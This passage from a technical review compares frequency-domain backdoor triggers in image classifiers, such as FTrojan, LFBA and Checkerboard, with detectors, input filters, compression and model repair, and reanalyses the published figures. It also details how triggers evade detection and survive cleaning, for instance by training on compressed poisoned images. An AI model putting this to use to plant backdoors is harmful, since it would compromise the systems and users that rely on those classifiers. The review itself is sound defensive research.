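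Zeng and colleagues don't state a false-alarm rate, but half of each test set was clean, so it follows from the detection rate D and the overall accuracy A, all in per cent:

$$F=100+D-2A$$

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 90.50% of triggered images and classified 94.10% of all images correctly. If the test set was half clean and half triggered, it wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean images. On GTSRB, the figure is 12.1%. Although the detector doesn't alter images, it could lower a system's clean accuracy by up to 12 points if the system counts every rejected traffic sign as an error.

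### A detector moved to another dataset

A defender may not have clean images that resemble the ones the classifier will receive. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. They also tuned each detector with 100 clean images from the new dataset and 100 disturbed versions. The last column of this table is again calculated with the formula.

| Trained on | Tested on | Triggered images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged |
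|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 92.55% to 100% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 96.18% to 99.99% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then tuned | GTSRB | 45.67% to 100% | about 17% |
| GTSRB | Chinese traffic signs | 86.83% to 100% | 71% |
| GTSRB, then tuned | Chinese traffic signs | 87.10% to 100% | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chinese traffic signs | 86.41% to 100% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, then tuned | Chinese traffic signs | 83.98% to 99.93% | 25% |

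The high detection rates in the untuned rows mean little, because those detectors also rejected most clean images. They had learned how much fine detail is normal in one dataset, and the new dataset had a different amount. Tuning reduced false alarms considerably, but on GTSRB it also cut detection of the Blend trigger from 96.18% to 45.67%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between the two datasets.

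Training on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB together reduced the false-alarm rate on the Chinese signs to 61% before tuning. After tuning, the rate was 29%, lower than the tuned GTSRB detector's but higher than the tuned CIFAR-10 detector's. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a defender can detect attacks by training on large public datasets, because high-frequency traces appear in every dataset. The traces do carry over, but the boundary between normal and suspicious detail changes from one dataset to another, and even the best tuned detector rejected about a quarter of the clean Chinese signs.

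### Retraining on smooth triggers

A smooth trigger lacks the excess fine detail that the detector relies on. On GTSRB, the original detector still caught 55.31% of images with the optimised smooth trigger, far above its false-alarm rate, so the trigger left some trace. Rejecting the flagged images lowered attack success from 97.86% to 40.97%.

Zeng and colleagues then retrained the detector on images with the smooth trigger. Detection rose to 85.53% and attack success fell to 13.27%. The F1 score, which reflects both missed triggers and false alarms, rose from 0.664 to 0.8628. If half the test images were clean, as in the earlier tests, these scores imply false-alarm rates of about 11% before retraining and 13% after, so retraining added few false alarms.

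Using the detector to clean the training set as well barely helped, lowering attack success from 13.27% to 13.03%. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images, so a detector that catches 85.53% of them leaves about 1.4% of the training set poisoned. FTrojan needed a poisoning rate of only 1% on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that attack success usually rose with the poisoning rate under defences that filter out suspicious training images. They suggest that such filters miss more poisoned images when the training set contains more of them.

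On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues first retrained the detector on a blurred pattern. It recognised that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed on other blurred patterns and on the optimised trigger. Retraining on the optimised trigger worked better, as the detector recognised this trigger with 82.49% accuracy and caught 89.37% of images with blurred patterns it had not seen. Attack success fell from 97.25% to 19.72%, or to 18.03% if the defender also cleaned the training set.

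In the detector's internal representation, images with the optimised trigger lay closer to clean images than images with any blurred pattern did. A boundary that separates clean images from images with the optimised trigger therefore also separates clean images from most of the easier cases.

However, the defender in these tests already had the attacker's trigger. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same optimised pattern, and the patterns it hadn't seen in training were all weaker. A defender could run the same search to produce triggers for training, but the results don't show whether a detector trained on one optimised trigger would catch another attacker's, which would be a more useful test.

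### Does the detector respond to frequency or to size?

Yin and colleagues tested the same kind of detector on their own 3S-Attack and on several others, including BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours in an image. The table lists their detection rates and reported PSNR values for these attacks, ordered from the largest average change on GTSRB to the smallest.

| Attack | PSNR, GTSRB | Caught, GTSRB | PSNR, Animal-10 | Caught, Animal-10 |
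|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIBA | 14.62 | 99.98% | 15.69 | 98.76% |
| ISSBA | 19.03 | 100% | 26.60 | 99.16% |
| BppAttack | 24.61 | 98.87% | 23.28 | 99.44% |
| WaNet | 31.22 | 6.11% | 29.59 | 4.36% |
| 3S-Attack | 32.78 | 1.46% | 30.83 | 0.98% |

The detector recognised 98.54% of clean GTSRB images as clean, so it wrongly flagged 1.46% of them. It flagged 3S images at the same rate, so it could not distinguish them from clean images on that dataset.

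Yin and colleagues attribute their attack's success to changing only a few frequencies, which follow no regular pattern. But on both datasets, the detector caught every attack in the table with a PSNR below 27 decibels and missed nearly every image from the two attacks above 29. The size of the change could explain these results just as well as its place in the spectrum.

FIBA's near-total detection is therefore weak evidence that defenders can catch low-frequency triggers. The trigger had a PSNR of 14.62 decibels, which means it changed pixels by a root mean square of 47 levels out of 255. The LFBA experiments used a much fainter version of FIBA, with a PSNR of 29.74 decibels on GTSRB, or about 8 levels. A fair test would vary the size and frequency of a trigger separately. Including FTrojan, a faint but regular trigger that Yin and colleagues left out, would also help.

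### Searching the spectra for outliers

Wang and colleagues tested whether a defender could find FTrojan images without training a detector on examples of disturbed images. They transformed a poisoned training set into frequency coefficients, standardised the coefficients, and used three general-purpose outlier detectors to rank the images by how unusual they were. With 5% of the images poisoned, only about 5% to 6% of the top-ranked images carried the trigger, roughly what picking images at random would give.

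General outlier detection is a weak test of whether the trigger is visible in the spectrum, because the detectors judge the image as a whole. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coefficients across its three channels, and FTrojan deliberately changes four, two in U and two in V. An unusual photograph can differ from the average in hundreds of coefficients. Poisoned images also share the same change, so they may form a small group of similar images rather than scattered outliers.

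A more specific search might detect the trigger. FTrojan adds 30 to the finest U coefficient, which is close to zero in most photographs. A histogram of that coefficient over the training set would probably have a second peak near 30. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test, but *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* gives a reason to expect it to succeed. In that study, the average spectrum of 10,000 FTrojan images has visible spikes in the middle and the bottom-right corner, where the attack puts its trigger.

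The same comparison shows no visible anomaly in the average spectrum of LFBA images. This fits the theory, since LFBA changes coefficients that already vary widely between photographs. But this is a comparison by eye, with no detection rate, so a trained network might still detect a difference that a person cannot see in a heatmap.

### Why a spread-out trigger defeats searches for a patch

Many older detectors were designed for small, strong triggers. The tests of FTrojan, LFBA and 3S-Attack against them all come from the attacks' own designers, who want their triggers to evade detection and may tune the detectors less carefully than their attacks. Wu and colleagues also complain that papers introducing new methods often compare them with few earlier methods, on few models and datasets. An attack designer's report that a detector worked is therefore stronger evidence than a report that it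 failed.

For each label in a trained model, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any image. In a model without a backdoor, every label usually requires a large pattern. If an attacker has used a small patch, the search should find an unusually small pattern for the target label. Neural Cleanse then compares the pattern sizes and raises an alarm if the resulting anomaly index exceeds 2.

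FTrojan changes almost every pixel, so Neural Cleanse, which favors small patterns in its search, has no small patch to recover. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it missed the backdoors on both GTSRB and CIFAR-10, where the index was 1.62 and 1.85, compared with 1.33 and 1.25 for clean models. A lower threshold would have caught both, but the tests included only one clean model per dataset, too few to estimate how many false alarms that threshold would cause. LFBA also stayed below the threshold on every dataset tested.

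Spreading a trigger across the image doesn't guarantee that it will evade detection. Neural Cleanse detected 3S-Attack on GTSRB, where the target label scored well above the threshold of 2. On Animal-10 the target label scored only 1.73, close to the 1.65 of a label that wasn't the target. Yin and colleagues suggest that the network sometimes learns to rely on a small pattern of pixels that recurs in the poisoned images. Neural Cleanse can detect the backdoor by finding that pattern, even if it doesn't resemble the trigger the attacker designed.

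ABS looks for backdoors in individual neurons. It stimulates each neuron in turn and checks whether this greatly increases the score for one label, whatever the input. It then reconstructs a possible trigger from any suspicious neurons and measures how often that trigger changes the model's answer. ABS therefore works best when one or a few neurons control the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the only dataset the available ABS program supported, the reconstructed triggers had a success rate of zero for both the clean model and the FTrojan model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a trigger scattered over the image affects many neurons, none of which is decisive alone, but they did not measure how many neurons the backdoor used.

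The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoor detection, similarly describes low-frequency triggers as a challenge for detectors that filter images or try to visualise the trigger.

### Mixing images and inspecting regions

STRIP checks images while the model is in use. It lays various clean images over the incoming one and records the model's predictions for the mixtures. For a clean input, the predictions should vary with the added image. A strong trigger should keep forcing the target label. STRIP measures the variation by entropy:

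$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Here p_c is the probability the model assigns to class c. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and highest when all classes have equal probability. STRIP rejects images whose mixtures have low entropy.

| Dataset | FTrojan images accepted | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.40% | 10.95% |
| GTSRB | 98.00% | 4.10% |

On GTSRB, STRIP rejected 2% of triggered images and about 4% of clean ones, so it did worse than rejecting images at random. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 22.60% of triggered images, but also more than a tenth of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of STRIP and used the best entropy threshold they could find.

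They attribute STRIP's failure to the large change in an image's frequency content when another image is laid over it. The linearity of the DCT suggests a simpler reason. Averaging two images halves every coefficient of the trigger. A bright white square is still conspicuous at half strength, but the default FTrojan trigger then changes pixels by only about one brightness level on average. The second image adds its own coefficients, but its high-frequency ones are usually small. STRIP therefore probably fails because the trigger is too faint to survive mixing, and not only because it covers the whole image.

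The entropy of LFBA images also largely overlapped with that of clean images on five datasets. Yin and colleagues found the same overlap for 3S-Attack on GTSRB and Animal-10, where STRIP did separate BadNets images from clean ones. Both papers show these results as graphs, without error rates.

Grad-CAM inspection relies on the trigger's location. If a model misclassifies a dog as a ship because of a white square in the corner, Grad-CAM's map of influential regions should highlight that corner. Februus uses the same map to select the region it removes. With FTrojan, the highlighted areas were similar to those for clean images, though generally somewhat larger. The maps for LFBA and 3S-Attack showed no unusual region either. This evidence all comes from selected example images, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the larger area alone could identify FTrojan images.

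Some recent detectors still search for triggers in particular regions of an image. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces TRIM, which divides an image into segments, paints over them one at a time, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. It skips segments larger than a quarter of the image because these probably contain the main object. TRIM then repairs the suspicious segments. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, with triggers of three by three pixels, it reduced average attack success from 97.94% to 3.77%. It was less effective against a trigger that varies from image to image, where attack success remained at 16.34%.

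Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did not test TRIM on a trigger written into chosen frequencies, and it would probably work poorly against one. Painting over a quarter of a 224-pixel photograph would leave about three quarters of the FTrojan pattern in place, and the attack worked with far less in Wang and colleagues' experiments on photographs of that size.

### Looking for traces inside the model

Activation clustering assumes that the model's internal activity differs between poisoned and clean images with the same label. It makes no assumption about the trigger's size, position or frequency. For each class, the defender records the model's activity on the training images and divides it into two groups. If the groups are unusually distinct, as measured by the silhouette score, the class may be the target of a backdoor.

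Yin and colleagues built 3S-Attack from features of the target class partly to avoid such differences. Activation clustering still detected it on both GTSRB and Animal-10, where the target class had a higher silhouette score than the clean classes. Yin and colleagues consider activation clustering extremely difficult to evade without access to the training process.

The method requires the training data, so it can't help someone who has received only a finished model. It might also miss attacks that poison very few images. The clean-label Checkerboard attack on CIFAR-10 needed only 20 poisoned images in a class of 5,000, and dividing the class into two groups might not isolate so few.

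Meta Neural Analysis needs only the finished model. The defender trains many clean and backdoored models, then trains another classifier to distinguish them. Zeng and colleagues tested it on models backdoored with their smooth trigger and measured the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

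The AUC was 0.0776, far worse than guessing. The method nearly always rated the backdoored model as less suspicious than the clean one. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of about 0.92, so the two kinds of model were still distinguishable despite the smooth trigger. The detector had learned signs of other backdoors that were reversed for this one.

Zeng and colleagues then included smooth triggers in the method's training, which raised the AUC to 0.694, but detection accuracy was still only 42.85%. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, random guessing would have been more accurate, even though the method now ranked models better. The threshold for flagging a model as backdoored may have been badly placed, so a defender would need to recalibrate it before relying on the method.

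## What does cleaning the input image do to attack success and clean accuracy?

Input cleaning alters every image to try to destroy any trigger while leaving the subject recognisable, so the defender does not have to decide which images contain a trigger. A defender can clean the training images, so that the model never learns the backdoor, or the images given to a trained model, so that they no longer activate it. Both approaches can lower clean accuracy because they also alter images that never had a trigger.

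### Cutting out a region and repainting it

Februus cuts out the region that most influences a prediction and repaints it. This should leave the main object intact if, as the method assumes, the trigger is compact and usually lies away from the centre of the image.

FTrojan's trigger fills the whole image. When Wang and colleagues ran the original Februus program against it with default settings, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.60%, while attack success was still 76.73%. They suggest that Februus removed large areas of the images and badly distorted them when it repainted those areas.

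The remaining 76.73% attack success doesn't necessarily show that the trigger survived, because the repainting may have made the model more likely to predict the target label. A classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the target label would have 10% clean accuracy and 100% attack success, with or without a trigger. Counting how often repainted clean images received the target label would show whether the repainting had this effect, but Wang and colleagues don't report that count.

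They also don't report how Februus performed against an ordinary patch in the same setup. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the collapse was due to FTrojan. In their explanation, they mention training on the repainted images, but Februus is meant for images that a finished model receives, so it is unclear whether they retrained the classifier.

### What a blur leaves of a trigger

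A blur needs no information about where the trigger is, only that the trigger consists of fine detail. The simple filter used earlier to explain roughness, which mixes half of each pixel with a quarter of each neighbour, can run first along the rows and then down the columns. Apart from small effects at the borders, this keeps the shape of a DCT pattern and multiplies its strength by

$$\cos^2\frac{\pi u}{2M}\;\cos^2\frac{\pi v}{2N}$$

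where u and v are the numbers of half-waves and the image has M by N pixels. For a 32 by 32 image, the formula gives these results:

| Position of the pattern | Strength left after the blur |
|---|---|
| (4,4) | 93% |
| (8,8) | 73% |
| (15,15) | 30% |
| (31,31) | less than 0.001% |

FTrojan uses the last two positions, so the blur removes one of its trigger's components completely and most of the other. A trigger in the low frequencies keeps most of its strength. The blur also weakens the photograph's own fine detail by the same factors, and the classifier may need that detail.

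### Filtering FTrojan

Wang and colleagues tested three filters against FTrojan. The Gaussian filter, a blur like the one above, averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives nearer ones more weight. The Wiener filter smooths flat areas more than busy ones. BM3D gathers similar patches from across the picture, transforms them together and discards the weak components, which are likely to be noise. Its parameter σ is the assumed amount of noise.

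| Filter | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | GTSRB: clean accuracy | GTSRB: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.05% | 99.97% | 96.63% | 99.25% |
| Gaussian, 3×3 | 69.72% | 26.38% | 90.81% | 8.45% |
| Gaussian, 5×5 | 53.21% | 19.48% | 89.20% | 6.40% |
| Wiener, 3×3 | 70.24% | 9.16% | 92.87% | 3.54% |
| Wiener, 5×5 | 61.04% | 5.84% | 89.79% | 3.08% |
| BM3D, σ = 0.5 | 82.34% | 15.84% | 92.31% | 4.42% |
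| BM3D, σ = 1.0 | 81.40% | 19.33% | 91.53% | 10.82% |

Wang and colleagues measure accuracy losses against a model that was never attacked, which classified 87.12% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Compared with that model, the 3×3 Gaussian filter lowered accuracy by 17.40 points and the weaker BM3D setting by 4.78. The backdoor had already lowered accuracy to 86.05% before any filtering, so the filters themselves account for 16.33 and 3.71 of those points.

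Some of the remaining attack success is probably ordinary misclassification. With the 5×5 Wiener filter, the model mislabels 39% of clean CIFAR-10 images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 4% of images from other classes would receive the target label, not far below the measured attack success of 5.84%. With the weaker BM3D setting, the same calculation gives about 2%, so most of the 15.84% attack success probably comes from the backdoor. Attack success was higher with the stronger BM3D setting than with the weaker one on both datasets, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

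They conclude that these defences face "a fundamental accuracy-robustness trade-off". The experiment can't establish that, because it tests only one trigger and doesn't test an unpoisoned model with the same filters.

### The same filters on other triggers

*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* provides part of the missing comparison, with results for the same filters and for JPEG compression on a BadNets patch, FTrojan and LFBA. The accuracy figures match those of its CIFAR-10 models. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

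| Cleaning | BadNets patch | FTrojan | LFBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.02% / 98.78% | 92.53% / 99.82% | 92.91% / 99.88% |
| Gaussian, 3×3 | 66.17% / 15.11% | 67.80% / 6.47% | 72.23% / 98.52% |
| Gaussian, 5×5 | 39.81% / 6.88% | 45.03% / 3.25% | 53.54% / 97.27% |
| Wiener, 3×3 | 69.53% / 96.02% | 69.11% / 10.54% | 71.92% / 98.22% |
| Wiener, 5×5 | 52.18% / 90.81% | 49.20% / 5.28% | 52.03% / 95.65% |
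| BM3D, σ = 0.5 | 87.39% / 98.44% | 87.34% / 15.84% | 88.31% / 99.09% |
| BM3D, σ = 1.0 | 86.03% / 94.07% | 86.40% / 19.33% | 86.70% / 98.04% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 88.98% / 97.85% | 89.22% / 9.36% | 82.72% / 89.75% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 78.84% / 92.59% | 79.66% / 8.58% | 76.19% / 75.93% |

The 3×3 Gaussian filter lowered the FTrojan model's clean accuracy by 24.7 points and cut attack success to 6.47%. It lowered the LFBA model's clean accuracy by 20.7 points but left attack success at 98.52%. Clean accuracy fell by a similar amount whether or not the filter removed the trigger, and the BadNets model lost 25.9 points. FTrojan is therefore unlikely to explain most of the loss, although the table has no unpoisoned model for comparison.

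Whether LFBA survives cleaning depends on which frequencies its trigger uses. When the same search could use all frequencies, the trigger it found worked only 7.81% of the time after the 3×3 Gaussian filter. Clean accuracy fell by 19.8 points, about as much as for the low-frequency version.

The patch results show that filters differ in more than strength. Clean accuracy was almost the same with the Gaussian and Wiener filters, but the Gaussian filter stopped most of the BadNets attacks and the Wiener filter hardly affected them. This is probably because the Wiener filter smooths less where brightness varies sharply, as it does around a patch. FTrojan's trigger also covers the flat areas, which the Wiener filter smooths most.

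JPEG compression at quality 90 reduced the LFBA model's clean accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with about 3 points for the other two models in the table and 2 for the version of LFBA that could use all frequencies. There is no obvious reason for a small low-frequency trigger to make a model so much more sensitive to mild compression. The table gives only one figure for each setting, so it doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

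The BM3D figures for FTrojan shouldn't count as an independent measurement. Both attack success rates, 15.84% and 19.33%, match the earlier ones by Wang and colleagues to two decimals, even though the classifiers were different, and both clean accuracies are exactly 5.00 points higher. The LFBA paper's main results for FTrojan on MNIST and GTSRB also repeat the earlier figures exactly. The Gaussian and Wiener results differ from the earlier ones and support the finding that low-pass filters weaken FTrojan.

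### Which images did the researchers clean?

A classifier trained on sharp images and tested on blurred ones is being tested on a kind of image it wasn't trained on. Blurring the training images as well removes this mismatch, so cleaning experiments measure different things depending on which images the researchers cleaned.

| Experiments | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, filters | Cleaned | Not stated |
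| LFBA | Left alone | Cleaned |
| Hammoud and Ghanem, JPEG and autoencoder | Left alone | Cleaned |
| Yang and colleagues, blurs, JPEG and DCT | Not stated | Cleaned |

Wang and colleagues write that they filtered the training data before feeding it to the model. If they had filtered the test images in the same way, a loss of 16 points from a 3×3 blur would be surprisingly large. Yang and colleagues applied a 3×3 Gaussian blur on CIFAR-10 and measured a clean accuracy of 93.08%, only 1.5 points lower than without the blur. In the LFBA experiments, which cleaned only test images, a blur of the same width reduced every model's accuracy to between 66% and 72%.

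Most likely, Yang and colleagues trained and tested on blurred images, while Wang and colleagues blurred only the training set, but neither paper confirms this. Wang and colleagues also used a smaller network, which may perform less well with blurred images.

### JPEG compression and autoencoders

JPEG compression splits an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and applies the DCT to each. It divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, so a coefficient smaller than half the step becomes zero. The steps are generally larger for fine detail than for coarse detail, and they grow as the quality setting falls.

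A rough estimate suggests that JPEG compression at quality 90 removes much of FTrojan's trigger. The attacker adds 30 to a coefficient of a 32 by 32 colour channel. That channel contains 16 JPEG blocks, so the energy of the change averages out to about 30/√16 = 7.5 per block. At quality 90, JPEG's standard step for fine colour detail is 20, so values below 10 round to zero. Many JPEG programs also halve the resolution of the colour channels, which is enough to remove FTrojan's finest pattern. The LFBA experiments agree with this estimate. Quality 90 cut FTrojan's success rate to 9.36% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points, while BM3D lowered clean accuracy by 5.2 points and left the attack's success rate higher.

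An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, usually losing some detail. Hammoud and Ghanem tested JPEG compression and an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 against FTrojan, FIBA and their own Fourier heatmap attack. Both methods cut attack success to zero for FTrojan and the heatmap attack. Clean accuracy fell by about 7 to 11 points, to between 82% and 87%.

FIBA, which mixes in low-frequency content, survived much better. JPEG compression lowered its attack success from 96.54% to 92.85%, and the autoencoder lowered it to 71.43%. As with LFBA, the defence reduced clean accuracy even when it failed to stop the attack. Clean accuracy fell from 92.51% to 83.80% with JPEG and to 82.33% with the autoencoder, about the same loss as with the other two attacks.

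An attacker who controls training can prepare the model for this kind of cleaning. Hammoud and Ghanem added cleaned versions of the poisoned images to the training set, and attack success then stayed above 80% at compression levels that lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. An attacker who can only contribute poisoned images has less control over how the model responds to compressed images.

This preparation sometimes lowered clean accuracy even when the defender did nothing. On CIFAR-10, the prepared models were about as accurate as ordinary backdoored ones. On GTSRB, a WideResNet-34 prepared for both JPEG and the autoencoder at a 3% poisoning rate had a clean accuracy of 89.46%, compared with 97.26% without the preparation. A victim who checked the model's accuracy before accepting it might notice such a drop.

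### Blurring the Checkerboard trigger

Yang and colleagues tested several kinds of cleaning on their own Checkerboard trigger, which should be easy to remove because nearly all of its energy lies at the highest frequencies. The second column below gives the calculated fraction of an ideal checkerboard's strength that remains after each blur, ignoring the borders. The mean filter weights all pixels in its window equally, and σ is the width of the Gaussian blur. The ImageNet results are for the 100-class subset, and each cell again gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

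| Cleaning | Checkerboard strength left | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.55% / 95.72% | 69.94% / 83.76% |
| Gaussian 3×3, σ = 0.5 | 33% | 94.29% / 95.97% | 69.50% / 80.26% |
| Gaussian 3×3, σ = 1.0 | 1% | 93.08% / 0.67% | 67.68% / 12.53% |
| Gaussian 3×3, σ = 2.0 | 8% | 92.47% / 0.85% | 67.13% / 9.68% |
| Mean, 3×3 | 11% | 93.00% / 65.07% | 67.18% / 50.23% |
| Mean, 5×5 | 4% | 88.41% / 1.18% | 67.53% / 10.53% |

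The calculation explains why a 3×3 mean filter left the attack working 65.07% of the time on CIFAR-10, even though it looks like a stronger blur than a 3×3 Gaussian filter with σ = 1.0 and had nearly the same effect on clean accuracy. The mean filter weights all nine pixels equally. In a checkerboard, five of those pixels have one sign and four have the other, so a ninth of the pattern remains. The Gaussian weights almost balance the two signs. The size of a filter's window is therefore a poor guide to how well it removes a particular frequency.

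These drops in clean accuracy are far smaller than those in the LFBA experiments. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian blur with σ = 1.0 practically eliminated the attack and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

### Removing only the finest patterns

A defender can also apply the DCT, set the highest-frequency coefficients to zero and transform back. Unlike a blur, this leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Yang and colleagues removed square groups of coefficients from the high-frequency corner. The table includes some of their JPEG results for comparison.

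| Cleaning | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Finest 2×2 coefficients removed | 94.70% / 47.64% | 69.15% / 50.25% |
| Finest 4×4 removed | 94.72% / 1.18% | 69.58% / 15.58% |
| Finest 8×8 removed | 94.90% / 0.55% | 68.85% / 2.33% |
| Finest 16×16 removed | 93.99% / 0.69% | 68.05% / 0.42% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 93.86% / 44.77% | 69.26% / 53.68% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 92.41% / 0.64% | 69.53% / 0.16% |
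| JPEG, quality 50 | 89.73% / 0.85% | 68.00% / 0.12% |

Removing the finest 8×8 coefficients cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from 95.72% to 0.55%. Clean accuracy was 94.90% with cleaning and 94.55% without. These figures are averages over five runs, and the difference in accuracy is too small to count as an improvement, but there is no sign that cleaning reduced accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, the same step cut attack success from 83.76% to 2.33% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. This is the clearest case in which cleaning removed a frequency-domain trigger with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

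The defence worked because it removed the right frequencies, but a defender won't usually know which ones those are. Even zeroing the highest-frequency 16×16 block of coefficients in a CIFAR-10 image, a quarter of the total, would remove only one of FTrojan's two components. The block covers positions 16 to 31 in each direction, and FTrojan's middle-frequency component is at (15,15). When Wang and colleagues trained a model with that component alone, the backdoor still worked.

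The JPEG results for Checkerboard deserve some caution because they don't fit how JPEG normally rounds coefficients. In an 8 by 8 block, a checkerboard that changes brightness by 10 levels has a highest-frequency coefficient of about 66. JPEG's standard brightness step for that coefficient is 30 at quality 85, so rounding should turn 66 into 60 and preserve most of the trigger. However, the reported attack success on CIFAR-10 is only 0.64%. A different table of step sizes or additional processing might explain this. The same calculation is consistent with the FTrojan results, because FTrojan's coefficients are much smaller.

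### Subtracting a known pattern

Yang and colleagues also considered a defender who knows the exact pattern. Their Checkerboard-Notch defence measures how much of the checkerboard Q an image x contains and subtracts it:

$$c(x)=\frac{\langle x,Q\rangle}{\lVert Q\rVert^2},\qquad \tilde{x}=x-c(x)\,Q$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two images pixel by pixel and adding the results. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 94.72%, but attack success only fell to 50.04%. On the ImageNet subset, clean accuracy was 69.12% and attack success was 53.30%.

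By this formula, the defence should have worked perfectly. Adding αQ to an image raises c(x) by exactly α, so the subtraction removes the whole trigger and gives the same result as for the clean image. The exception is an image with pixels that are already nearly black or white. The attacker has to clip those pixels to the allowed range, so the added pattern is no longer an exact checkerboard and the subtraction does not remove all of it.

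A stronger trigger pushes more pixels to the limit, which fits the finding that doubling the trigger's strength at attack time raised success on CIFAR-10 to 89.19%. It is less clear whether clipping can account for half of all triggered images, and Yang and colleagues don't examine this. Comparing attack success on images with and without very dark or bright areas would test the explanation.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that these defences target less well. Yang and colleagues made their pattern coarser and poisoned more images. On CIFAR-10, attack success was then 51% to 71% under the two stronger Gaussian blurs and 25% to 52% when the defender zeroed high frequencies. Because they made both changes together, the results don't show how much each contributed. When the trigger wasn't amplified at attack time, the coarser version still succeeded much less often on cleaned images than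 the original did on uncleaned ones.

### Compressing the whole dataset before training

Many image collections go through lossy compression before anyone trains on them, whether or not the owner is worried about backdoors. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed both clean and poisoned images, trained on the decompressed versions, and measured accuracy on decompressed images as well. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 64 by 64 pixels first. The main experiments used Mbt-2018, a compression method based on neural networks. These are the results for FTrojan with a ResNet-18 classifier:

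| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Clean accuracy, FTrojan | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.57% | 92.21% | 12.53% |
| GTSRB | 99.22% | 95.72% | 30.61% |
| CelebA, 8 classes | 76.90% | 75.25% | 31.16% |

An unpoisoned model trained with the same compression was 1.4 points more accurate than the FTrojan model on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB the gap was 3.5 points, possibly because erasing the trigger leaves the poisoned images in the training set with wrong labels. The main results don't include models trained without compression, so they don't give the full accuracy loss from compression itself. But the 93.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to the 93.92% that Hammoud and Ghanem measured for an unpoisoned ResNet-18 on uncompressed images, which suggests that the loss was small.

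The last column may overstate the backdoor's strength. If the attack success rate counts images that already belong to the target class, even a model without a backdoor would score around 10% on CIFAR-10. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues' target class makes up 28% of the training images. If Li and colleagues used the same target, 31.16% would be only slightly above the score of a model without a backdoor. GTSRB has 43 classes, so class size is unlikely to explain the 30.61% there, and some of the backdoor probably survived.

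The result for FTrojan was similar across compression methods. With JPEG 2000, BPG and two other neural methods, attack success on CIFAR-10 was between 11.89% and 13.07%. Clean accuracy was 1.5 to 2.6 points below that of an unpoisoned model.

Compression was less reliable against WaNet, an attack that warps images. On CIFAR-10, WaNet's attack success rate after compression was 77.58% with ResNet-18 but only 16.74% with MobileNetV2. Whether a trigger survives compression therefore depends on the classifier as well as the trigger.

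Li and colleagues also studied attackers who compress the images themselves before releasing them and can make the compression preserve the details that carry the trigger. This raised FTrojan's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 12.53% to 94.91%, with a clean accuracy of 91.32%. The victim decodes the files with ordinary software and has no reason to notice anything unusual.

A defender can respond by compressing the images again with JPEG. On GTSRB, this cut the restored FTrojan attack's success rate to between 10.83% and 25.56%, depending on the JPEG quality. It worked less well against a trigger that Li and colleagues built into the compression by varying how much detail different parts of the picture keep. That attack still succeeded 73% to 97% of the time.

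They also applied a Gaussian blur with a width of three pixels to test images carrying this second trigger. Attack success was 98.72% and clean accuracy was 91.62%. Judging by the accuracy, the dataset was probably CIFAR-10, where the model scored 93.28% without the blur. If so, accuracy fell by less than two points, compared with 20 or more in the LFBA experiments, which also blurred test images. The most likely reason for the difference is that the images here were enlarged to 64 by 64 pixels, so a three-pixel blur covers half as much of the picture in each direction.

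## What does repairing the model do to attack success and clean accuracy?

Model repair changes a trained model's weights, not the images. It suits a defender who has downloaded a finished model and cannot access the training set. Most repairs need a small set of images known to be clean. Repair can lower clean accuracy because a network uses many of the same weights for ordinary images and for the trigger.

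### What each repair assumes

Fine-tuning continues training the model on clean images. It relies on the model losing the link between trigger and target label once no training image reinforces that link.

Fine-pruning is based on the assumption that triggered and clean images activate different neurons. The defender runs clean images through the model, deletes the neurons that hardly activate, and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy.

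Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the backdoored model. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean images. The defender then trains the other copy, the student, on the same images, with a penalty when its attention (where its inner layers respond most strongly) differs from the teacher's. If fine-tuning hardly weakens the teacher's backdoor, the student learns from a model that still has it.

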